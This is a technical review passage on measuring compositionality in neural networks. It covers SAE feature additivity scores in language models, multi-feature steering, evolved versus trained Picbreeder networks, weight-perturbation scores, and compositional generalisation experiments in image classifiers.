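In case 1, each feature always adds 1, so the residual is 0. In case 2, each feature adds 1 by itself and 3 when the other is present. The best sum gives each feature its average effect of 2 and misses every output by 0.5, so the mean squared error is 0.25. The outputs have a mean of 1.5 and a variance of (2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 6.25) / 4 = 2.25. The residual is therefore 0.25 / 2.25, or about 0.11.

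A pairwise model adds a term for each pair of features, which counts only when both features are kept. In case 2, a term of 2 makes up the difference between 1 + 1 and 4, so the new residual, SAR₂, is 0. With two features the fit is always exact, because four coefficients can match any four outputs. With 16 features, the pairwise model has 137 coefficients to fit the outputs of 65,536 possible subsets. Any remaining error comes from three or more features acting together.

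#### Ranking combinations

Someone choosing which features to keep may only need to know which combination gives the higher output. Suppose two combinations have true outputs of 5 and 3, but the additive model predicts 3.8 and 4.1, which puts them in the wrong order. The true difference is 2 and the predicted difference is −0.3, so the error in the difference is 2.3. Whenever the order is wrong, this error is at least as large as the true difference. A model with a small total error therefore can't often reverse combinations whose true outputs are far apart.

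Ma and colleagues turn this into a theorem about random pairs of subsets. They take the squared difference between each pair's true outputs, count it as zero if the model ranks the pair correctly, and divide the average by twice the variance of the output. The result is at most SAR₁ for the best additive model and at most SAR₂ for the best pairwise model. But a large residual doesn't guarantee ranking mistakes. In case 2, the additive model orders all the outputs correctly.

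### Results on three language models

Ma and colleagues tested Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B on six behaviours: copying a repeated name, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a gendered pronoun, recalling a fact, the task with Ann and Tom, and comparing numbers. For each prompt they sampled 384 subsets of features, keeping each feature with 50% probability. They fitted the models on 256 subsets and tested them on the other 128.

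The median SAR₁ ranged from 0.015 to 0.082 across the 18 combinations of model and behaviour, so individual effects usually explained more than 90% of the variation. In all three models, copying and verb agreement were more additive than factual recall.

An older experiment found much less additivity. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, disabled random sets of filters in image classifiers and fitted a model that predicts the output by adding up each filter's effect. The predictions had an average correlation with the true outputs of 0.74 for a small network, which leaves about 45% of the variation unexplained, and 0.65 for a larger one. But Shah and colleagues disabled up to 10% of the filters throughout the network at once, while Ma and colleagues changed 16 features at one point, so the difference in results is weak evidence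 about which networks are more additive.

#### Rotated features

Low residuals could mean only that the later layers are nearly linear. To test whether the SAE's features matter, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with random mixtures that have the same total. For example, with three contributions a, b and c, the mixtures could be (2b + 2c − a)/3, (2a + 2c − b)/3 and (2a + 2b − c)/3, which add up to a + b + c.

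The original features had a lower median residual than the mixtures in all 18 settings. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median was 0.022 for the features and 0.120 for the mixtures. But for comparing numbers in the same model, the medians were 0.065 and 0.066, and the features had a lower residual than the typical mixture on only 54% of prompts.

The comparison may also favour the SAE. Keeping only the first mixture in the example leaves feature a at minus a third of its normal strength, but SAE features are never negative. The mixtures can therefore put the model into states it would not normally reach, which might cause some of the extra interaction.

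#### Pairs and depth

Adding pairwise terms to the additive model improved the ranking of new subsets in all 18 settings. Rank fidelity, the rank correlation between predicted and true outputs, rose from 0.978 to 0.996 on average. Replacing the 120 pairwise terms with 120 random three-way terms gave worse rankings in every setting, so the improvement didn't come just from having more coefficients. The additive model already ranked subsets very well, though, which left little room for improvement.

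The residual also tended to be lower in later layers, falling between the earliest and latest layers tested in eight of nine comparisons. For copying in Mistral-7B, it fell from 0.177 at layer 8 to 0.020 at layer 24, but for copying in Llama it rose from 0.200 to 0.256. Part of the usual decline does not depend on which features are tested, because fewer layers remain in which they can interact. The residual for the random mixtures also fell in eight of nine comparisons.

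### Steering with several features

Researchers can also steer a model by adding feature directions to its activations, rather than removing features. *CorrSteer* (2025) describes a method that picks features whose activity correlates with correct answers, then checks whether adding them helps. Ma and colleagues took 16 of its published features, each from a different layer of Llama-3.1 8B. They measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions with 1,024 combinations of these features, half for fitting and half for testing.

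| | Individual effects | With pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Residual, all questions | 0.642 | 0.389 |
| Rank fidelity, all questions | 0.587 | 0.779 |
| Rank fidelity, chemistry | 0.317 | 0.713 |
| Rank fidelity, law | 0.506 | 0.416 |

Individual effects predict much less here than in the removal experiments. One likely reason is that a direction added at layer 12 changes the activations that reach all the later steered layers. Another is that the output is measured as accuracy. Suppose the right answer trails by 3 points and each of two features adds 2 to its score. The effects on the score are additive, but accuracy is 0 with neither feature, 0 with either one alone, and 1 with both, which gives a residual of 1/3.

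The pairwise model ranked combinations less accurately than the additive model in four of the 14 subjects (law, mathematics, economics and engineering). It may have been fitting noise, since each subject had only 100 questions.

Still, ignoring interactions can make steering less effective. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) reports that some single features steered a model better than all the apparently helpful features together.

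### Is additivity the right standard?

A solution can apply one function to the result of another without having additive effects. Suppose one feature makes a network add 3 to a number, and another makes it double the result. Starting from 1, the output is 1 with neither feature, 4 with the first, 2 with the second and 8 with both. The network has two reusable operations and applies them in turn, but the residual is 0.08, about equal to the highest median in the removal experiments.

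If the experimenter records the logarithm of the output instead, doubling always adds the same amount and the residual is 0. So the score depends on the scale used to measure the output as well as on the mechanism.

In the two-step question about a film, the director's name affects the answer because a later step uses it to look up a birth year. The name's effect on the score for "1942" depends on whether the question asks for a birth year, so an additive model may miss part of that effect even if the network carries out both steps perfectly.

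This kind of composition can be hard to tell from addition by looking at the answers. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, found groups of SAE features for particular countries and for properties such as "capital". They asked Gemma 2 2B for the capital of China, disabled the groups for "China" and "capital", and amplified those for "Nigeria" and "language". The model answered "English". Swapping both groups in this way worked 90% of the time for facts about countries, 64% for translating words and 19% for transforming verbs.

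The model may have applied "language of" to Nigeria, or it may have reached the same answer by addition. Suppose "Nigeria" adds 1 point each to "Abuja" and "English", and "language" adds 1 point each to "Chinese" and "English". "English" then wins with 2 points. SAR could help distinguish these possibilities, because the residual for the "English" score would be 0 if the points add up, and 1/3 if the score rises only when both groups are active.

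#### Perfect scores without subroutines

If everything after the chosen layer amounts to a weighted sum, SAR₁ is 0 for any features, even random mixtures of the original ones, and even if the network has no subroutines. Ma and colleagues also define the residual as 0 when the output never changes, so a network whose output doesn't depend on any of the chosen features gets a perfect score, much as a constant code does under tree reconstruction error.

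Features can have additive effects even when each one changes several concepts. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, steered two small language models with SAE features for the tense, voice, sentiment and subject area of sentences. The effect of steering with two features was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (R² between 0.93 and 1.00). But most features also changed unrelated concepts. A feature for positive sentiment might, for example, also make a sentence sound more scientific. The ratio of a feature's effect on its own concept to its total effect on the others averaged only 0.25 to 0.62.

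#### Different interactions with the same score

SAR doesn't distinguish between features that have an effect only together and features that can replace each other. If the output is 1 only when both features are present, the outputs for neither feature, each one alone, and both are 0, 0, 0 and 1. If either feature is enough, they are 0, 1, 1 and 1. The residual is 1/3 in both cases because the calculation squares the interaction, which removes its sign.

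*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of replacement among the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses for the task with names. The right name originally had a lead of 2.57 over the wrong one. Removing three heads that normally write the right name changed that lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads took over. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

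The opposite pattern appears in a model of single-cell biology. According to *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), the effect of removing two features together was on average 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, and for three features it was 0.59 times the sum. The paper attributes this to redundancy, but features that need each other would also produce a shortfall, since removing any one of them would already have the full effect.

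### Which features and which subsets?

SAR describes only a chosen set of features, and all the others stay in place. If a chosen feature interacts with one outside the set, the additive model includes the interaction in the chosen feature's own effect. Choosing more features can therefore reveal more interaction. When Ma and colleagues increased the number of features from 6 to 20 in Gemma-3 1B, the median residual for comparing numbers rose from 0.046 to 0.087.

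A different SAE would also give different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared just 30% of their features when they differed only in their random starting weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) found that features in a large SAE are often combinations of features from a smaller one.

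Features that seem to match may have different effects. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) compared the effect of removing a feature from an image model with the effect of removing its closest match from another SAE. The effects were nearly the same for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model, layer and size of the SAE.

This may matter less for SAR than these figures suggest, because SAR uses the most active features. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that the features that appeared in nearly all of them accounted for most of the performance in reconstructing activations and predicting the next word.

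The residual also depends on how subsets are sampled. With a 50% chance of keeping each feature, half of the 16 strongest features are missing on average, which is a severe disturbance. Raising the chance to 90% would lower the residual for case 2 in the first table from 0.11 to 0.02 without changing the network. When Ma and colleagues subtracted only half of each removed contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine settings.

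Sampling the subsets also introduces some random error. Across five new sets of 384 subsets for the same prompts, SAR₁ typically varied by about 14%, while the additive model's rank fidelity varied by 0.4%.

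## Have these measures shown which architectures or training methods are more compositional?

Researchers who want a network to combine reusable parts need to know which designs and training methods make this more likely. A score can help them choose only if the comparison is fair:

- The networks must do the same task equally well. Otherwise a network that ignores its input may win, as constant codes do on several measures.
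- The score must apply to every candidate. Topographic similarity for messages, for example, can't compare a network that sends messages with one that doesn't.
- Each method needs several training runs, because scores can vary widely from run to run, as they did for Chaabouni and colleagues' codes.
- The researchers must also test the networks on new combinations, and must not use the results of that test to calculate the score.

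Even then, two methods are too few to test whether a score predicts generalisation. Half the time, a meaningless score would also be higher for the method that generalises better. With five methods, it would rank them all correctly only once in 120 tries.

The test on new combinations matters because a compositional representation doesn't guarantee generalisation. *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2025) describes two ways generalisation can fail, found first in a mathematical model and then in ordinary image networks. One is shortcut bias, where the network relies on a coincidence in the training data. The other is memorisation leak, where the network memorises part of the answer for each training combination. For example, a network trained on 2 + 3 might count the 2 as 1.6 and the 3 as 2.4, then add a value of 1 stored for that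 particular pair. It has no stored value for a new pair, so its answer is too small.

No published comparison seems to meet all four requirements. Uselis and colleagues came close when they found a correlation between additive structure and accuracy in vision embeddings, but their score was not independent of the accuracy.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Two networks can produce the same output and look very different inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Each image is drawn by a network that takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. A visitor picked one or more of 15 images as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT altered the parents' networks to produce the next generation. Every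 neuron in these networks also has a value for each pixel, so researchers can display its activity as a picture.

One of the evolved networks draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained a network with the same architecture by gradient descent, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull, and the two images look identical. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and different neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, symmetry appears only in the final output, and changing a single weight distorts the image in a meaningless way.

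Based on this and similar cases, they propose the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, which holds that training a network towards one fixed objective tends to make it fractured and entangled. A network is fractured if it computes the same thing separately in several places, as Csordás and colleagues' networks did when they learned addition twice. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, for example if changing the hair colour also changes the leaves in the background.

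The evidence for the hypothesis is striking, but Kumar and colleagues judged the networks by eye, without a numerical score, and analysed only three images in depth. They published every weight change, not just selected examples. They also found the same contrast when they varied many weights at once in random directions, which makes it less likely that the trained copy is tidy in some other coordinate system.

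The weight test may also favour Picbreeder's networks because of how they were bred. NEAT makes new images partly by changing weights, and people bred only from the images they found interesting. A network whose weight changes gave interesting variations would therefore have had more descendants than one whose changes gave blobs.

The cause of the contrast is also unclear. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that used NEAT to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks were much larger than the originals, which suggests that the open-ended search mattered more than evolution itself. Kumar and colleagues don't claim that gradient descent always produces fractured networks.

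The evidence that larger models are fractured inside is mostly their inconsistent behaviour. GPT-3, from 2020, could add up three pencils, two pens and four erasers but not three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4 got both right. Kumar and colleagues reply that a model may stop making such mistakes and still be fractured inside, so behaviour alone can't refute the hypothesis. *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* (Freeborn, 2026) defends a weaker version, in which fragmented solutions are the default but training can produce unified ones under some conditions.

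### A score based on changing single weights

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, turned the weight test into a number. They add 0.5 to one weight, redraw the image, and ask a vision-language model (Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking) whether it still shows a skull. They repeat this for every weight that isn't zero:

score = weights that pass / all non-zero weights

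If a network has 400 non-zero weights and the skull remains recognisable after 72 of the changes, the score is 0.18.

Do and colleagues suspected that gradient descent does find some reusable parts but buries them among redundant ones. Their remedy, similarity-based pruning, works as follows:

1. Draw the activity of each neuron in a layer as a picture and find the neuron with the most similar picture, by cosine similarity.
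2. If the similarity is above a threshold, remove one of the two at random.
3. Train the remaining network further, then repeat.

The threshold is 1 divided by the number of active neurons in the layer. With 20 neurons it is only 0.05, so the method also removes neurons that are not very similar. In one case it reduced the skull network from 5,477 weights to 343.

The table compares this method with three standard pruning methods (Lottery Ticket, Wanda and LLM-Pruner) that leave the same number of weights. It also compares two optimisers, which adjust the weights during training. Muon has a setting for how many steps it uses to prepare each adjustment. The last row almost certainly shows the original evolved networks.

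| Network | Skull | Butterfly | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery Ticket | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Wanda | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LLM-Pruner | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Similarity pruning, Adam | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Similarity pruning, Muon | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Similarity pruning, Muon with 20 steps | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Evolved originals | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

Do and colleagues conclude that it matters more which connections remain than how many.

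They also tried networks with up to three more or three fewer layers. For each image, the score peaked at one depth and fell quickly on either side. The best depth for the skull was 12 layers, and they report that the compositional structure disappeared completely with 11 or 13.

More complex images, measured by how poorly they compress as PNG files, tended to need more layers. Do and colleagues use this to predict the best depth, with a margin of six layers either way. If one layer too many destroys the effect, finding the best depth could still require trying up to 13 depths.

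#### A theory of the best size

Do and colleagues also try to explain why compositional solutions are rare. Suppose a task has P parts, and a network has L layers of W neurons. They argue that the share of good solutions that are compositional is at most:

W! / [(W − P)! × W^(P(L − 1))]

The share falls as the network gets wider or deeper. For three parts, they predict that the best network has two layers of six neurons. The formula gives 120 / 216, or 0.56, for this network, but their table gives 0.0026 because it divides by 6⁶ instead of 6³. They also write that the share approaches 1 at this size, so that training has no other solution to reach. But the formula gives only an upper limit, which can't show that the share is high, and a limit of 0.0026 would mean that the share is low.

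Their simulations support the prediction about width better than the proof does. They trained ten networks of each size to add together as many as three striped patterns, and compositional solutions were most common with six neurons per layer. They scored these networks differently, by whether each neuron responded to only one pattern. All eight combinations of the three patterns were in the training data, so the simulations didn't test generalisation.

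#### What the weight score rewards

A weight that has no effect on the output passes the test. Suppose a network uses 100 weights to draw the skull, and changing any of them ruins it. If the network also has 300 weights leading to neurons that never affect the output, its score is 300 / 400 = 0.75 instead of 0.

Redundancy can raise the score too. If a network computes the skull ten times in separate parts of the network and averages the results, a change inside one copy has only a tenth of its usual effect on the image, so the judge will probably still recognise a skull. But this network is an extreme case of fracture, which the score should penalise.

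Idle weights don't seem to explain the published scores, because they would have raised the scores of the standard pruning methods as well. One of those skull networks had 1,404 weights, so a score that rounds to 0.00 means at most seven of them passed.

It's unclear what counted as a pass. In the main text, a yes from the judge means the image still shows the same thing. In the appendix prompt, the judge is asked whether the altered image shows a meaningful change, such as a missing part or a different object. If a yes there counts as a pass, a weight that has no effect on the image fails, and one that turns the skull into an apple passes. The appendix version would fit the idea that a good weight controls something meaningful, but it measures nearly the opposite of what the main text describes.

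The size of the weights matters as well. Suppose a signal passes through weights of 2 and 3, which multiply it by 6. Weights of 20 and 0.3 also multiply it by 6, so the two networks compute the same function. But adding 0.5 to the first weight raises the output by 25% in the first network and by 2.5% in the second. Optimisers and pruning methods can differ in how large they make the weights, which could affect the scores.

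The judge is a fairly small model, and Do and colleagues give no figures for how often it agrees with people. They acknowledge it is imperfect but argue that its scores match what they see in the pictures of the neurons.

The comparison also falls short of the requirements for a fair one, because the networks trained with Muon fitted the images more closely than those trained with Adam. Do and colleagues see this as evidence that better training leads to more compositional solutions, but the score might instead depend on how well the network draws the original image. The table also gives only one number for each setting, without showing how much it varies between runs.

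Most importantly, the experiment doesn't test new combinations. Each network draws one image and sees the whole image in training. The results therefore can't show that a network with a score of 0.28 generalises better than one with a score of 0, even though Do and colleagues describe compositionality as the foundation of generalisation. They came closest to testing reuse when they trained one network to draw all three images. After the same pruning, they found no compositional structure in it.

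### Five thousand image classifiers

Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) tested new combinations in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*. They trained more than 5,000 networks to name the attributes of objects in pictures, such as colour, shape and size.

Their evaluation controls how many attributes the test objects share with the training objects. An easy test might withhold only small blue squares from training. The training data would still contain large blue squares, small red squares and small blue circles, so a network that treated "blue square" as a single unit could pass. A harder test withholds every blue square, every small square and every small blue object. A small blue square then shares at most one attribute with any training object, so the network has to handle colour, shape and size separately.

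Earlier studies used different versions of this test, so their results are hard to compare. Camposampiero and colleagues kept the training data at roughly 60% of each set of pictures in every version. Nearly all networks scored perfectly on familiar combinations, and none could handle attribute values that were missing from training. Between these extremes, accuracy usually rose as the test objects shared more attributes with the training objects.

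They then compared three designs, all based on a standard network called ResNet-18:

- A monolithic network uses the same weights for all attributes until the final readouts.
- An explicitly disentangled design has a separate network for each attribute.
- An attribute-invariant network has a separate first layer and readout for each attribute, but shares all the weights in between.

The table shows accuracy on new combinations for four of the six sets of pictures, averaged over three runs. An answer counts as correct only if every attribute is right.

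| Design | Extra parameters | MPI3D | I-RAVEN | Cars3D | CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | none | 41.6% | 11.3% | 33.9% | 24.7% |
| Attribute-invariant | 6% to 16% | 54.0% | 66.2% | 43.9% | 54.3% |
| Explicitly disentangled | 300% to 600% | 70.8% | 76.1% | 46.7% | 54.0% |

Over all six sets, the attribute-invariant networks beat the monolithic ones by an average of 23.4 percentage points. They run the shared layers once for each attribute, so they save parameters but not much computation.

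Differences in ordinary accuracy don't explain the advantage of separate networks. In another experiment, Camposampiero and colleagues left out combinations of only two attributes at a time and ran each setting five times. These are some of the results for pictures of cars:

| Network | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.9% | 52.3% |
| ResNet-101 | 95.7% | 59.7% |
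| ResNet-101, pretrained | 82.5% | 26.3% |
| Explicitly disentangled | 96.4% | 73.4% |

Size doesn't explain the advantage either, because ResNet-101 has more parameters than two copies of ResNet-18. Pretraining on ordinary photographs usually made generalisation worse, but the pretrained network in the table also did worse on familiar combinations, so that comparison is less fair. Lepori and colleagues found that pretraining had no clear effect on whether vision networks have separate subnetworks.

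This is good evidence that keeping attributes apart in the architecture improves generalisation. But Camposampiero and colleagues calculated no internal score to compare with these accuracies, so the result doesn't support any measure of compositionality. "Disentangled" describes how they connected the network, and they acknowledge that neither design guarantees independent attributes.

They prove that in an attribute-invariant network, training adjusts the first layer for shape only in response to mistakes about shape, but that layer can still use colour as a clue. In the harder test, no blue object in the training data is a square, so even a separate shape network could learn to rule out "square" for any blue object.

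The designs also differ in other ways. For example, the explicitly disentangled networks have a special readout that treats neighbouring values, such as similar sizes, as similar answers. Camposampiero and colleagues found that this readout made little difference on most sets of pictures but clearly helped on one.

### Separate inputs are not enough

In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured what happens inside networks that receive a horizontal position x and a vertical position y and must draw a blurry spot there. Separate input neurons carry x and y. The training data includes every value of x and every value of y, but no spots in one region of the image, usually the centre.

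The networks failed in that region by drawing several spots instead of one, roughly adding together training images with the right x and training images with the right y. This happened with several ways of encoding the positions and with two types of network.

To see where the separation breaks down, Liang and colleagues calculated a factorisation metric for each layer. Let a be the change in the layer's activity when x increases slightly, and b the change when y does. Then:

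factorisation = 1 − |a · b| / (|a|² + |b|²)

If a is (1, 0) and b is (0, 1), the changes are at right angles and the metric is 1. If b is (1, 1), it is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. If a and b are the same, it is 0.5, the lowest possible value. A score of 0.6 therefore indicates much more mixing than it might seem to.

The metric and the accuracy of linear readouts for x and y both fell gradually from layer to layer. Liang and colleagues conclude that the later layers mix the positions together again as they turn a few numbers into an image.

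#### Drawing each part separately

Liang and colleagues found two ways to make the networks generalise, both of which force each network to draw x and y as separate images before combining them. They call this forced rendering.

One way is to change the architecture so that the network learns a full-sized picture for each value of x and each value of y, and to penalise complicated pictures during training. The resulting pictures are vertical and horizontal stripes. Without the penalties, the same architecture had the lowest error on familiar positions and the highest on new ones. A penalty on the number of patterns in each picture helped slightly. A penalty on variation within the patterns helped much more but increased the error on familiar positions. Using both penalties gave the best results on new positions.

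The other way is to change the training data. Liang and colleagues trained an ordinary network on pictures of single stripes, one for each value of x and y. When they asked for a new position, it drew a vertical and a horizontal stripe that crossed there. After they added some spots from outside the missing region to the training data, it drew proper spots inside the region too. Doubling the image width doubled the number of training images needed with this method, compared with about an eightfold increase when training on spots alone.

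Comparing networks with and without the penalties is fairly informative, because the architecture and task stay the same and Liang and colleagues ran each version many times. But they chose the penalties and training data using their knowledge that a spot lies where two stripes cross. It is unclear what would correspond to a stripe in a task whose parts nobody has identified.

#### Did the metric predict success?

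A perfect factorisation score doesn't show that a network has solved this task. When trained only on stripes, the network drew a cross made of two stripes instead of a spot. Away from the edges of the image, both shapes score 1, because moving either one sideways and moving it up change the image in unrelated ways.

Liang and colleagues' main results give the factorisation metric only for networks that failed to generalise. For the networks that generalised, they show how much each layer stretches or compresses the space of positions, and find that this distortion is more even than in the failed networks. The metric therefore helps describe the failure, but the results don't show that it predicts success. They could test this by calculating the metric for every run in the comparison of penalties, where they already know the error on new positions.
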